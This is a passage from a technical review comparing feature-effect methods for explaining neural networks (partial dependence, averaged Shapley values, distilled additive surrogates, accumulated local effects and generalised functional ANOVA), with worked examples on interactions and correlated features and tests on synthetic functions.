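With three independent features, Herren and colleagues obtain

φ₁ = f₁ + ½(f₁₂ + f₁₃) + ⅓f₁₂₃

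and the pattern continues for any number of features: each pure interaction is an equal split among the features in it. Sampling only some of the feature sets need not spoil the split. Herren and colleagues find that if a network with p features has no interactions beyond pairs, 2p well-chosen sets are enough to divide every pair correctly.

Each pure interaction averages to zero over the other features, so the averaged curve for x₁ contains only f₁, which is again the centred partial dependence curve.

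This result does not depend on splitting interactions equally. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of measuring a feature's influence on one prediction. The pure effect excludes interactions, the partial effect includes a portion of each (as Shapley values do), and the full effect includes all of them. One example contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is equally likely to be −1 or 1. For x₁, the pure effect is 0, the partial effect is 1.5x₁x₂ and the full effect is 3x₁x₂. At a fixed x₁, all three average to zero over x₂. The paper proves that such measures differ only by weighted pure interactions if they use the same kind of average to leave out features. With independent features, they therefore all give the same curve, whatever the weights.

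Before averaging, the differences can be large. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) describes a case with a constant of 5, main effects of 5 and −2, and an output of 12. The additive part is 8, which leaves an interaction of 4. Splitting the interaction equally between the two features gives Shapley values of 7 and 0. Someone looking at this case alone might conclude that the second feature was irrelevant, when its main effect and its half of the interaction cancel.

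Averaging Shapley values within one region of the data can also mislead if the values were computed on all the data. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) gives an example in which a feature's effect has a slope of 3 in one region and −3 in another, depending on a second feature. Plotting each region separately gives slopes of 1.5 and −1.5, because the Shapley values assign half of the interaction to the second feature. Recomputing the Shapley values within each region gives slopes close to the true ones.

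### Main, total and distributed effects

Tan and colleagues state that additive explanation methods distribute interactions in different ways, which seems to conflict with these results. Part of the conflict comes from their terms. They start from a formula already split into single-feature and two-feature pieces, and define three kinds of effect:

- **The main effect** of a feature uses only its single-feature piece.
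- **The total effect** also includes every interaction piece that contains the feature.
- **A distributed effect** lies in between, with each interaction divided among its features. Tan and colleagues put both Shapley values and distillation in this group.

Take F = 3x₁ + x₁x₂, with both features uniform on [0, 1]. In Tan and colleagues' terms, the main effect of x₁ is 3x₁. Averaging F over x₂ gives the curve 3.5x₁, which is the total effect of x₁ in their terms and its main effect in functional ANOVA terms. The partial dependence curve and the surrogate's curve both have this slope of 3.5. Shapley values are a distributed effect, but they split the pure interaction (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) and not the product as written, so their averaged curve also has a slope of 3.5, rather than the 3.25 that would result from giving x₁ half of the product.

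On [−1, 1], the product averages to zero, so both definitions give 3x₁. Tan and colleagues observe this for the x₁x₂ term in their ten-feature test function, where total and main effects are equal despite the interaction.

They also warn that total effects overcount a feature's influence. This is true of effects measured by variance, such as Sobol′ indices, which *Variance components and generalized Sobol’ indices* (2012) describes as sums of variance components from the ANOVA decomposition. For x₁x₂ on [0, 1], each feature has a main effect of 3/7 of the variance and a total effect of 4/7, because the pure interaction counts towards both features' totals. The total effects add up to 8/7, and on [−1, 1] they add up to 2. Centred total-effect curves don't overcount when features are independent, because the pure interaction has already averaged out of both curves.

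### What differences remain

When features are independent, a single set of curves minimizes squared error, and partial dependence, distillation and averaged Shapley values all converge on it. Any differences between their curves must then come from estimation. Tan and colleagues regard all the allocations as valid and see no way to measure which is better, but there is a choice between them only when features are correlated. In their experiment with independent features, they found similar curves and attributed the differences in smoothness to estimation, since trees produce steps and averaged Shapley values use fewer points than partial dependence for each part of a curve.

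The size of such errors is easy to estimate for x₁x₂ on [−1, 1], where the correct curve is flat. Suppose the data have 300 rows.

| Method | Rows behind each point on the curve | Typical error near x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 300 | 0.03 |
| Shapley values averaged in 20 bins | 15 | 0.08 |
| Surrogate with 20 freely fitted steps | 15 | 0.14 |

Partial dependence has the smallest error because it reuses every row at each grid value. The surrogate has a larger error than the Shapley curve because its steps average the whole interaction, while each Shapley value contains only half of it. Smoothing, bagging or more data would reduce the surrogate's error. With 17,000 rows, it would be about 0.02 even without smoothing.

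Selbæk and Hammer measured a small difference of this kind on their five synthetic designs with independent features. Curves from Shapley values had a lower R² against the model than partial dependence curves on all five, by 0.005 on average, as one would expect if averaging Shapley values adds noise to curves that partial dependence estimates directly.

Gradient curves are an exception, because they can have the wrong shape even without any interaction, and more data wouldn't correct this. If a network computes x₁², its gradient is 2x₁, and multiplying by x₁ gives a curve of 2x₁², twice the true effect.

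## What changes when features are correlated

Features in real data are usually correlated. In the bicycle hire data, for example, most hot hours are in summer. With correlated features, partial dependence, distillation and averaged Shapley values produce different curves for the same network, and more data doesn't remove the differences.

### One product, four sets of curves

Suppose a network computes F = x₁x₂ exactly, and both features have a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation r. The comparison also includes the conditional mean, E[F | x₁], which can differ from partial dependence when features are correlated.

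Among rows that share a value of x₁, the average of x₂ is r·x₁ and the average of x₂² is r²x₁² + 1 − r². The mean output over all rows is r. These three averages are enough to find each curve for x₁, and the corresponding curve for x₂ has the same shape.

- **Partial dependence** sets x₁ to z in every row and averages z·x₂. Since x₂ averages zero over the whole dataset, the curve is flat, whatever the correlation.
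- **The conditional mean** averages x₁x₂ only over rows with the given x₁, which gives r·x₁². After centring, the curve is r(x₁² − 1).
- **Averaged Shapley values** start from ½(x₁x₂ − r) in each row, because both partial dependence curves are zero and the two features split the rest equally. Averaging over rows with the same x₁ gives (r/2)(x₁² − 1).
- **The distilled surrogate** must leave errors that average zero at every value of x₁, since otherwise a change to the curve would improve the fit. For two features, this means that the centred conditional mean equals the curve for x₁ plus the average of the curve for x₂ among rows with that x₁, an identity that Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, also gives. If both curves have the form c(x² − 1), the identity becomes r = c + c·r², so c = r/(1 + r²).

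All four curves therefore have the form c(x² − 1), and for positive r all except partial dependence are U-shaped. To find how well the sum of the two curves reproduces the network, note that F has variance 1 + r², each x² has variance 2, the two squares have covariance 2r², and each square has covariance 2r with F. Adding the curves to the mean output gives

R² = 8cr/(1 + r²) − 4c²

For the surrogate, this simplifies to R² = 4r²/(1 + r²)².

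| Method | c | R² at r = 0.2 | R² at r = 0.5 | R² at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Averaged Shapley values | r/2 | 11% | 55% | 98% |
| Distilled surrogate | r/(1 + r²) | 15% | 64% | 99% |
| Conditional mean | r | 15% | 60% | 34% |

The surrogate's R² equals the additive share because no additive function fits better. It rises from zero to 99% as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, even though the network always computes the same product, with no additive term. High fidelity is therefore not evidence that a network combines its features additively.

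The conditional mean does badly at high correlations because each curve includes much of the other feature's effect, so adding the curves counts that effect twice. Selbæk and Hammer warn that with p features, a sum of conditional means can overcount by roughly a factor of p.

### Correlation as a substitute for the interaction

The surrogate's success comes from an identity:

x₁x₂ = ½x₁² + ½x₂² − ½(x₁ − x₂)²

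The product x₁x₂ equals (x₁² + x₂²)/2 − (x₁ − x₂)²/2. When the features are strongly and positively correlated, x₁ and x₂ are close in most rows, so the last term is small and the product is nearly the average of the two squares, which is additive.

The substitution fails on rows that go against the correlation. At r = 0.5, the surrogate predicts 2.9 for both (2, 2) and (2, −2), while the network outputs 4 and −4. The large error on the second row hardly affects the surrogate's fidelity, because rows near (2, 2) are about 200 times as common as rows near (2, −2).

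A change in the data can make the surrogate very inaccurate even if the network stays the same. The surrogate fitted at a feature correlation of r = 0.5 has an R² of −0.89 on independent features, much worse than always predicting the mean. If the correlation were −0.5 instead, a newly fitted surrogate's curves would be upside down.

The substitute can even be a feature that the network ignores. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal features, and a third feature x₃ equals x₁x₂ plus independent noise with variance ¼. The network still computes x₁x₂, but the line 0.8·x₃ explains 80% of the variance in its output, so a distilled surrogate would have a steep curve for x₃. The partial dependence curve for x₃ is correctly flat, because changing x₃ never changes the output. The surrogate's curve could mislead someone checking whether a network uses a protected characteristic such as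 race.

Partial dependence has the opposite weakness. At x₁ = 2, it averages the outputs for x₂ = 2 and x₂ = −2 with equal weight, so 4 and −4 cancel. In the data, when r = 0.5, rows with x₁ = 2 have an average x₂ of 1 and an average output of 2. The flat curve shows the average output if someone set x₁ without regard to x₂.

For a single row, the effect of x₁ is a straight line with slope x₂, neither flat nor U-shaped. The two methods average these lines differently, so they would still disagree even if the network's outputs were perfectly reliable for every combination of features.

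### Extrapolation

Real networks' outputs for unusual combinations of features may also be unreliable. Partial dependence uses such outputs whenever it sets a feature to a value that doesn't fit the rest of the row. In the bicycle data, setting the temperature to 35 degrees in every row creates rows with hot January nights. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model with features for sex and pregnancy, which would have to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

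Correlated features make partial dependence curves unreliable only when the model is also flexible. In a linear model, the slope of the curve equals the feature's coefficient, whatever the correlation. A network is much less constrained where it has no training data, so two networks that agree on the data can disagree widely elsewhere.

Hooker and Mentch generated 200 points with two features, x₁ and x₂, at a correlation of 0.9 and a response equal to x₁ plus a little noise. They repeated this 100 times, each time training a network with 20 hidden units. The networks' predictions varied much more in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, than along the diagonal where the data lay. Random forests were instead systematically wrong in the corners, which made the irrelevant x₂ seem to matter.

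*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows that when features are correlated, a network can predict held-out data well and still give inaccurate partial dependence curves. Apley placed 200 points close to the line x₂ = x₁, generated responses from x₁ + x₂² plus noise, trained a small network, and repeated this 50 times. The networks had a cross-validated R² between 0.965 and 0.975, about as high as the noise allows. Yet in many repetitions the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to reveal the true effects. Held-out rows come from the same narrow band as the training rows, so they can't reveal errors outside it.

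These curves misrepresent the data-generating function, but they may still describe the network accurately, since they average outputs it produces. If the network will later be used on rows that break the old correlation, its behaviour there is worth knowing. Otherwise, the curves mix its behaviour on realistic inputs with behaviour that will never affect anyone.

The Shapley values defined earlier have the same weakness, because their calculation combines some feature values from one row with the remaining values from other rows. Averaging the Shapley values into curves doesn't remove the effect of unrealistic combinations.

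Hooker and Mentch warn that averaging only over realistic combinations could be strongly misleading. This method draws a separate curve for each row, keeps only the part where the feature's value is plausible for that row, and averages what remains. Different rows then contribute at different values of x₁, so changes due to x₂ can look like effects of x₁. Hooker and Mentch regard additive surrogates as a way to avoid extrapolation. Distillation does avoid it, since it runs the network only on real rows, but it can replace one kind of misattribution with another, as the x₃ example shows.

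The same choice applies to single-number importance scores, which can either ignore the correlation between features or account for it. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that when features are highly correlated, the two kinds of score often differ drastically, and both have serious shortcomings.

### Concurvity

Correlation also makes the surrogate's individual curves hard to determine. In linear regression, collinearity means that one feature is nearly a weighted sum of the others. The equivalent in additive models is concurvity, where a curve of one feature is nearly a sum of curves of the others. Part of an effect can then shift from one curve to another with little change in the predictions.

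In the x₁x₂ example, the best surrogate has identical curves for the two features. Suppose we force the curve for x₂ to be flat and refit the curve for x₁. The fidelity falls to 2r²/(1 + r²):

| Correlation | R² with both curves | R² with a flat curve for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 90% |
| 0.99 | almost 100% | 99% |

At a correlation of 0.99, the two versions have nearly the same fidelity, but one shows two equally important features and the other shows x₂ having no effect. With a finite sample, the choice between them may depend on noise, the smoothing penalty or the order in which the algorithm updates the features. Such choices can greatly change the curves, as in Chang and colleagues' reoffending models, which had nearly equal losses but very different curves for race. Fitting surrogates to several resamples of the rows, and with more than one algorithm, would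 reveal some of this instability.

Features can also overlap inside the network. In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) study the last hidden layer, whose units combine linearly to give the output. They record the patterns in that layer twice, first with one feature active and the others at zero or another baseline, then with that feature at its baseline and the others active. They build the feature's curve from the part of the output that its own patterns can reproduce and the other features' patterns can't, which reduces double counting.

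On a synthetic benchmark with known component functions, this method scored 0.989 for recovering them, and a common way of estimating Shapley values scored 0.966. The method requires that the two sets of patterns don't overlap completely, so it can't handle the most extreme cases. Running a network with all but one feature at a baseline can also create a combination that never occurs in the data, although Caicedo and colleagues write that the method avoids extrapolation into unlikely combinations.

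### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), changes a feature only slightly in each row. For one feature, the procedure is:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals with about equally many rows.
2. For each row in an interval, run the network twice, with the feature at the upper and then the lower edge of the interval and the other features unchanged.
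3. Subtract the lower output from the upper one, and average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and centre the resulting curve.

Taking differences within a row removes the effects of correlated features. If F = x₁ + x₂², then the x₂² term appears in both outputs and cancels, leaving only the width of the interval. The accumulated curve for x₁ is therefore the correct one, a straight line with slope 1. The conditional mean would add the average of x₂² among rows with that value of x₁. For any additive network, ALE and partial dependence both recover the correct curves up to a constant, but ALE doesn't need outputs far from the data. In Apley's 50 repetitions with networks, the ALE curves were close to the true effects every time.

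ALE also takes little compute, since it runs the network only twice per row however many intervals there are. Apley tested it on census records of 30,162 people with a boosted tree model. Each ALE curve took about 9 seconds with 500 intervals, while each partial dependence curve took about 9 minutes with 100 grid values. The ALE and partial dependence curves were nearly identical, so correlated features don't always produce a visible difference.

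ALE doesn't solve the problem of interactions. For F = x₁x₂, a small increase in x₁ changes the output in proportion to x₂, which averages r·x₁ among nearby rows. Adding up these changes gives (r/2)(x₁² − 1), the same curve as averaged Shapley values. (Apley's paper gives the coefficient as r, but its own definition implies r/2.) When r = 0.5, x₂ averages −1 among rows near x₁ = −2, so the curve slopes down there, and it averages 1 near x₁ = 2, so the curve slopes up. The curve joins slopes from different groups of rows, so no single row follows it as x₁ changes.

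Apley acknowledges that it is unclear whether this curve or the flat partial dependence curve is more meaningful, or whether main effects mean anything when features are dependent and interact strongly. The surrogate is also a better additive summary than ALE at r = 0.5, where it reproduces 64% of the variance and ALE's curves reproduce 55%. Selbæk and Hammer couldn't distinguish ALE from partial dependence by fidelity on real data. They suggest that ALE's advantage with correlated features may be offset by its difficulty with interactions, but they didn't test this.

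ALE plots can still extrapolate when features are very strongly correlated, because moving a row to the edge of a wide interval can take it outside the data. Narrow intervals, however, contain few rows and give noisy averages. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricted designs for ALE plots as one of three ways to reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

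### Functional ANOVA for dependent features

When features are correlated, the averaging formulas for functional ANOVA no longer separate main effects from interactions. Charles Stone developed a version for dependent features in 1994, and Giles Hooker recast it in 2007 as an optimisation problem called the generalised functional ANOVA. This version still expresses F as a sum with one component for every set of features, but fits all the components to F together, over the actual distribution of the data.

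The components must satisfy hierarchical orthogonality, which means that the product of a component and any function of a smaller subset of its features must average to zero. So f₁₂ must be orthogonal to every function of x₁ alone and every function of x₂ alone. No such function can reproduce any part of f₁₂, which makes it a pure interaction for this distribution. f₁ and f₂ don't have to be orthogonal to each other.

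If an additive network computes F = x₁ + x₂ and the features are correlated, any method that forces the main effects to be uncorrelated must distort them, as Apley points out. The generalised decomposition can keep x₁ and x₂ as they are. Bénard describes it as sparse because it includes an interaction only when components with fewer features can't represent the function.

With only two features, f₁₂ is orthogonal to every additive function, so the constant and the two main effects together are the best additive fit. For x₁x₂ at r = 0.5, the main effects are 0.4(x₁² − 1) and 0.4(x₂² − 1). Each has variance 0.32, their covariance adds 0.16, and the pure interaction has variance 0.45. These add up to the output's variance of 1.25. Leaving out the covariance, as the formula for independent features does, would give an additive share of 51% instead of the correct 64%.

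With three or more features, the main effects may not add up to the best additive fit. In the earlier example where x₃ is a noisy copy of x₁x₂, the product is already orthogonal to all functions of x₁ alone and of x₂ alone, so the decomposition assigns the whole output to f₁₂ and gives all three features flat main effects. The additive surrogate reproduces at least 80% of the variance through x₃, because f₁₂ doesn't have to be orthogonal to functions of x₃. The choice between the two sets of curves depends on whether the goal is to predict the network's output or to show which features it uses.

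The main obstacle has been computing the decomposition. Hooker's method needed an estimate of the features' joint density, which is difficult with many features, and had to solve for all the components together in one large system of equations. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere and colleagues give an explicit set of building blocks for each component. Each block is a product of Legendre polynomials, one for each feature in the set, divided by the joint density of those features. Averaging over the data multiplies by the same density, which cancels the division and leaves zero, because each polynomial integrates to zero over its feature's range. The blocks therefore satisfy hierarchical orthogonality automatically, and finding the decomposition only requires estimating their coefficients by least squares.

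Ferrere and colleagues prove that every function with finite variance has a unique and stable representation in these blocks, provided that the features have bounded ranges and the joint density never comes arbitrarily close to zero. The second condition excludes datasets with impossible feature combinations, such as pregnant men, and these are also the datasets where extrapolation is most worrying. The normal distribution fails both conditions, though one can check the x₁x₂ example directly. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011), by Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, had already extended the decomposition itself to features with unbounded ranges.

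*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar construction for categorical features. It allows some combinations of feature values to be impossible, but the decomposition may then not be unique. The paper also describes a shorter version with only a constant, the main effects and a remainder. This version has the same target as a distilled surrogate because the remainder is orthogonal to every single-feature function.

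The practical estimator for continuous features is still a proof of concept. It keeps only main effects and, where needed, pairwise interactions, uses polynomials of limited degree, and estimates the densities from the data. Ferrere and colleagues tested it on a function with known components and an irrelevant third feature. The estimated curves were close to the true ones and nearly flat for the irrelevant feature, but the other methods they tried did about as well. The test was limited because the distribution they chose can't have a correlation above one third between any two features. They leave open how fast the estimation error shrinks as the sample grows.

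### Refitting as a test for dependence

Selbæk and Hammer also use their fitted multipliers to detect dependence between features. Rescaling partial dependence curves can't improve the fit when features are independent, so a clear gain in R² on held-out rows suggests that the features are dependent.

To test the diagnostic, they gave every pair of the eight features in their synthetic data the same correlation. They drew ten datasets at each correlation, each with 2,000 rows and yes-or-no labels. The three products would have accounted for 20% of the variance of the log-odds if the features were independent. They trained four kinds of model: a multilayer perceptron (a fully connected network), a support vector machine with a smooth kernel, and two kinds of tree ensemble. The table gives the gain in R² as a percentage of its value without multipliers. For comparison, the first row gives the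 range over the five designs with independent features.

| Correlation | Multilayer perceptron | Support vector machine | Gradient boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.4 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 |
| 0.30 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.60 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.85 | 59.0 | 38.0 | 7.1 | 3.9 |

The gain from refitting rises steeply with correlation for the network but remains small for the tree ensembles. At a correlation of 0.85, the original curves had an average R² of 0.541 for the network, compared with 0.885 for gradient boosting and 0.905 for random forests. Refitting raised the network's average R² by 0.272, so the network's original curves had roughly the right shapes but the wrong heights.

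Selbæk and Hammer suggest that the difference comes from extrapolation. For unusual combinations of features, a tree ensemble's predictions stay within the range of values it learned from the data, whereas smooth models can return outputs that are too high or too low, which changes the height of the curves. They say they haven't tested this explanation. Doing so would require comparing partial dependence on and off the data.

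Extrapolation may not account for the whole gain. The additive part of their formula includes x₃², so the partial dependence curve for x₃ is U-shaped. When x₃ and x₄ are correlated, stretching that curve can partly approximate the product x₃x₄, which would improve the fit even for a network that had learned the formula perfectly. The tree ensembles could benefit in the same way, but their gains are small, which suggests that this isn't the main cause. The output scale may also contribute, since Selbæk and Hammer explain these classifiers' predicted probabilities, and converting log-odds to probabilities creates further interactions. Their only regression design has a correlation of 0.20, so we can't tell from it whether the large gains would also occur without that conversion.

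They conclude that leaving the curves unscaled lowers R² by only 1% to 2% at correlations typical of real tabular data. The loss seems to be larger on their own real datasets, where refitting raised the R² of partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, averaged over 13 datasets and the four kinds of model. Some of this increase could be due to noise or coarse grids, which can also give a curve the wrong height.

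The size of the gain varies too much between kinds of model to measure the strength of the dependence. The negative values for random forests show that even the gain without dependence differs between kinds of model, so each kind needs its own baseline from independent data.

The diagnostic can also miss strong dependence. In the x₁x₂ example, both partial dependence curves are flat, and multiplying a flat curve by any number leaves it flat, so the gain is zero at every correlation, even when a surrogate reproduces 99% of the variance. Fitting a distilled surrogate as well would reveal the dependence, because with independent features and enough data the surrogate couldn't outperform the summed partial dependence curves.

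## Tests on networks trained on a known function with interactions

Researchers who train a network on data from a known formula can derive what its effect curves should look like and compare them with the curves they get from the network. Tan and colleagues first did this for distilled surrogates, then added partial dependence and averaged Shapley values in the revised paper, published in *Machine Learning* in 2023.

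### The test function

The test uses two formulas, one additive and one with interactions:

F₁(x) = 3x₁ + x₂³ − π^(x₃) + exp(−2x₄²) + 1/(2 + |x₅|) + x₆ log|x₆| + √(2|x₇|) + max(0, x₇) + x₈⁴ + 2cos(πx₈)

F₂(x) = F₁(x) + x₁x₂ + |x₃|^(2|x₄|) + sec(x₃x₅x₆)

The ten features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Two, x₉ and x₁₀, appear in neither formula and serve as noise. The function sec is 1/cos, which is close to 1 when its input is small.

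Tan and colleagues generated 50,000 rows from F₂ and trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units. Of the other depths they tried, networks with one hidden layer mostly underfitted, while those with three or four fitted the training data almost perfectly but did worse on held-out data. They report a root-mean-square error of 0.21 on F₂ for the chosen network. The standard deviation of F₂ is about 2.4, so the network left less than 1% of the variance unexplained.

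### What the curves should show

Because the features are independent, all three methods should give the same curves, and each interaction should add its average over the other features.

On this range, x₁x₂ is a pure interaction, so it should leave no trace in the curves for x₁ and x₂.

For |x₃|^(2|x₄|), fix x₄ and average over x₃. Positive and negative values of x₃ give the same result, so the average is

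∫₀¹ t^(2|x₄|) dt = 1/(2|x₄| + 1)

This equals 1 at x₄ = 0 and falls to ⅓ at x₄ = ±1, with a sharp peak at zero. The feature's own term, exp(−2x₄²), has a rounded peak there, so the interaction should make it pointed.

The same interaction affects x₃ differently. Averaging over x₄ gives (x₃² − 1)/(2 ln|x₃|), which is 0 at x₃ = 0 and rises steeply on both sides, reaching 0.22 at ±0.1 and 1 at ±1. This should add a narrow dip at x₃ = 0 to the falling curve −π^(x₃).

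The last interaction is very weak and should raise the curves for x₃, x₅ and x₆ by only about 0.07 from the middle of their range to the ends. The table compares the height range of each feature's own term with the range of what the interactions add.

| Feature | Range of its own term | Range of the addition | Shape of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6.00 | 0 | none |
| x₂ | 2.00 | 0 | none |
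| x₃ | 2.82 | 1.07 | notch at zero |
| x₄ | 0.86 | 0.67 | cusp at zero |
| x₅ | 0.17 | 0.07 | slight rise towards both ends |
| x₆ | 0.74 | 0.07 | slight rise towards both ends |

The curves for x₇ and x₈ should match those for F₁, and the noise features should have flat curves.

### What the curves showed

The results matched these predictions. The surrogate's curve for x₂ was the same with and without the interaction, and the curve for x₄ had the cusp. Tan and colleagues report that they recovered the curve for x₈ perfectly. The curve for x₉ stayed near zero.

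In the revised paper, the distilled, partial dependence and Shapley curves for x₁ and x₂ did not visibly differ from the feature's own term. For x₃ to x₆, all of them also included the average of the interactions, most clearly for x₃, x₄ and x₅. This was probably less clear for x₆ because the addition is small relative to that feature's own term. In the table, the addition is equally small for x₅ and x₆, but it is over a third of the range of x₅'s own term and less than a tenth of x₆'s. Tan and colleagues judged the Shapley curves slightly closer than the others to the expected ones.

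The curves were compared with the predicted ones by eye, and the distance between them wasn't measured. A visual comparison is enough to confirm a cusp or a flat line, but not to determine how accurately a method recovers the height of the notch in x₃.

### Why the surrogates' error was 0.35

The tree and spline surrogates each reproduced the network's outputs with a root-mean-square error of 0.35, which is larger than the network's own error and may mean they fit poorly. To check whether a better fit was possible, we can split the variance of each interaction term into the part that additive curves can express and the part that is pure interaction.

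| Term in F₂ | Variance | Part that curves can express | Pure interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 0.111 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Power term in x₃ and x₄ | 0.101 | 0.094 | 0.007 |
| Secant term in x₃, x₅ and x₆ | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.214 | 0.095 | 0.119 |

The pure interactions have a total variance of about 0.119, so no additive function can reproduce F₂ with an error below √0.119, or about 0.345. This lower bound was calculated from the formula; Tan and colleagues do not report it.

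It also shows that the network learned interactions. A purely additive network would have had an error of at least 0.345, well above 0.21.

The floor applies to F₂, but the surrogates imitate the network. Because the network's error was 0.21, its own pure interactions could have a root-mean-square size anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.56. The surrogates of a similar network trained on the additive F₁ had an error of only 0.07 to 0.08. If the surrogates of the F₂ network came as close to its best additive fit, that network's floor was at least √(0.35² − 0.08²), or 0.34. Almost all of the surrogates' error of 0.35 would then come from pure interactions, and neither more data nor more flexible curves would have reduced it much.

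The largest omission is the product x₁x₂, which accounts for 93% of the pure interaction variance but is not visible in any plot. The curve for x₂ rises by 2 as x₂ moves from −1 to 1, but in the formula the same change adds 4 when x₁ = 1 and nothing when x₁ = −1. Although the curve is the correct average, someone using it to predict the effect of a change in x₂ would be wrong in almost every row.

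### Why this is a mild test

The pure interactions account for only about 2% of the variance of F₂, again calculated from the formula. A surrogate with an error of 0.35 therefore has an R² of about 98%, even though it leaves out x₁x₂. We can't infer from this result how informative the curves would be for a network that relies heavily on interactions.

The test also can't distinguish the methods well, because its features are independent. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) argues more generally that simple test functions work as sanity checks, but that they and the models trained on them may be too simple to reveal significant differences between explanation methods.

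### Designs with stronger interactions

The formula that Selbæk and Hammer used to test refitting has an adjustable interaction strength. In full, its additive part A and its product part H are:

A(x) = 1.2x₁ + 0.9 sin(1.5x₂) + 0.8(x₃² − 1) + tanh(2x₄) + small linear terms in x₆, x₇ and x₈

H(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 0.8x₅x₆

They rescale both parts to have mean 0 and variance 1, then add them with weights √(1 − τ) and √τ. H contains only interactions because the features are independent and have mean zero, so the additive share of the formula's variance is 1 − τ. The five designs set τ to 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, which lowers the additive share from 1.00 to about 0.25. The feature x₅ appears only in the product x₅x₆, so its curve should be flat in every design, even at τ = 0.75, where that product accounts for about 18% of the formula's variance.

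In these designs, fitted multipliers changed the R² of partial dependence by at most 0.3% for multilayer perceptrons. If strong interactions had given the curves the wrong height, the multipliers should have helped more as τ rose, but there was no such trend.

The parameter τ controls the additive share of the formula's log-odds, but only indirectly that of the network's output, which complicates the results. First, Selbæk and Hammer draw yes-or-no labels from the formula's log-odds but explain the network's probabilities. If the log-odds are roughly normal with the designs' standard deviation of 2.5, converting them to probabilities lowers an additive share of 100% to somewhere around 90%. Second, the network may not learn the formula's interactions at full strength, since each design has only 2,000 rows, a quarter of which are held out for testing.

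*Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) uses a formula with an even smaller additive share:

y = x₁²x₂(1 + x₃) + noise

The three features are independent and normally distributed, and both x₂ and x₃ have a mean of −1. The factor 1 + x₃ therefore averages zero, which makes the partial dependence curves for x₁ and x₂ exactly flat. Only x₃ has a sloping curve, which accounts for about 10% of the variance of the noise-free formula. Each tuned model, refitted on 100,000 new rows, had a nearly flat curve for x₁. More data can't fix this, because a model that learned the formula perfectly would have an exactly flat curve for x₁.

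An interaction can also show up in one feature's curve but not in the other's. *SAILS* (2026) tests its method on a formula with five interactions that all involve x₁, including x₁x₂, x₁²x₄ and x₁·exp(x₃), with every feature uniform between −1 and 1. When the features are independent, the term x₁²x₄ adds nothing to the curve for x₁, because x₄ averages zero, but it adds x₄/3 to the curve for x₄, because x₁² averages ⅓. The term x₁·exp(x₃) adds about 1.18x₁ to the curve for x₁ and nothing to the curve for x₃. So even if a feature's curve matches its own term, the feature may still be part of an interaction that changes another feature's curve.

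### Explaining the true function first

*SAILS* applies its method directly to the formula, without training a model, so any error comes from the explanation method or the finite sample. When researchers explain a trained network, the network's errors also affect the result.

*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) separates these errors for effect curves. It takes the partial dependence of the true function as the ground truth and splits the expected squared error of a trained model's curve into squared bias and variance. Squared bias is the error that remains after averaging over many training runs, and variance is how much the curve changes from run to run. Computing the curve from a finite number of rows adds variance. The F₂ test uses only one trained network, so it can't separate bias from variance. If the notch in x₃ came out too shallow, for example, we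 couldn't tell whether this kind of network always smooths it or only did so in that training run.

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, runs every synthetic experiment at two levels, first on the true function and then on models trained on noisy samples from it. The method being tested compares two effects of a feature in a given row:

- **The standalone effect** is the average change in output when the feature's value from this row replaces the value in other rows. It equals the height of the centred partial dependence curve.
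- **The in-context effect** is the average difference between the output for the row itself and its output when the feature takes values from other rows.

The interaction effect for a row is the difference between the standalone effect and the in-context effect, and the curve leaves it out. One of Oh's formulas is 2x₁ − 5x₁x₂ + x₃, with features uniform between 0 and 1. Since x₂ averages ½, the curve for x₁ has a slope of −½. For a row with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the standalone effect is −0.25 and the in-context effect is +1, so the curve has the wrong sign for that row even though the additive share of the formula is about 78%.

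Oh uses eight such formulas, each with eight features, and trains on 3,000 rows. In the main comparison, the methods score all 28 pairs of features in each of 20 test rows, and Oh repeats this with five random seeds. If a formula has k interacting pairs, precision is the fraction of the k highest-scoring pairs that interact in the formula. The table compares a pairwise version of Oh's method with k-SII, an index that extends Shapley values to pairs of features.

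| Measure | Oh's method, true function | Oh's method, multilayer perceptron | k-SII, true function | k-SII, multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.998 | 0.856 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| Largest score for a pair that doesn't interact, in standard deviations of the output | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.000 | 0.022 |
| Correlation with the exact interaction | 0.991 | 0.968 | 0.982 | 0.975 |

Both methods are almost perfect on the true function, so their mistakes on the networks must be related to the networks themselves. Even for networks trained on the purely additive formula, the largest false score was 0.023 standard deviations with Oh's method and 0.012 with k-SII, compared with zero for the true function. This is direct evidence that the networks contain small interactions absent from the formula.

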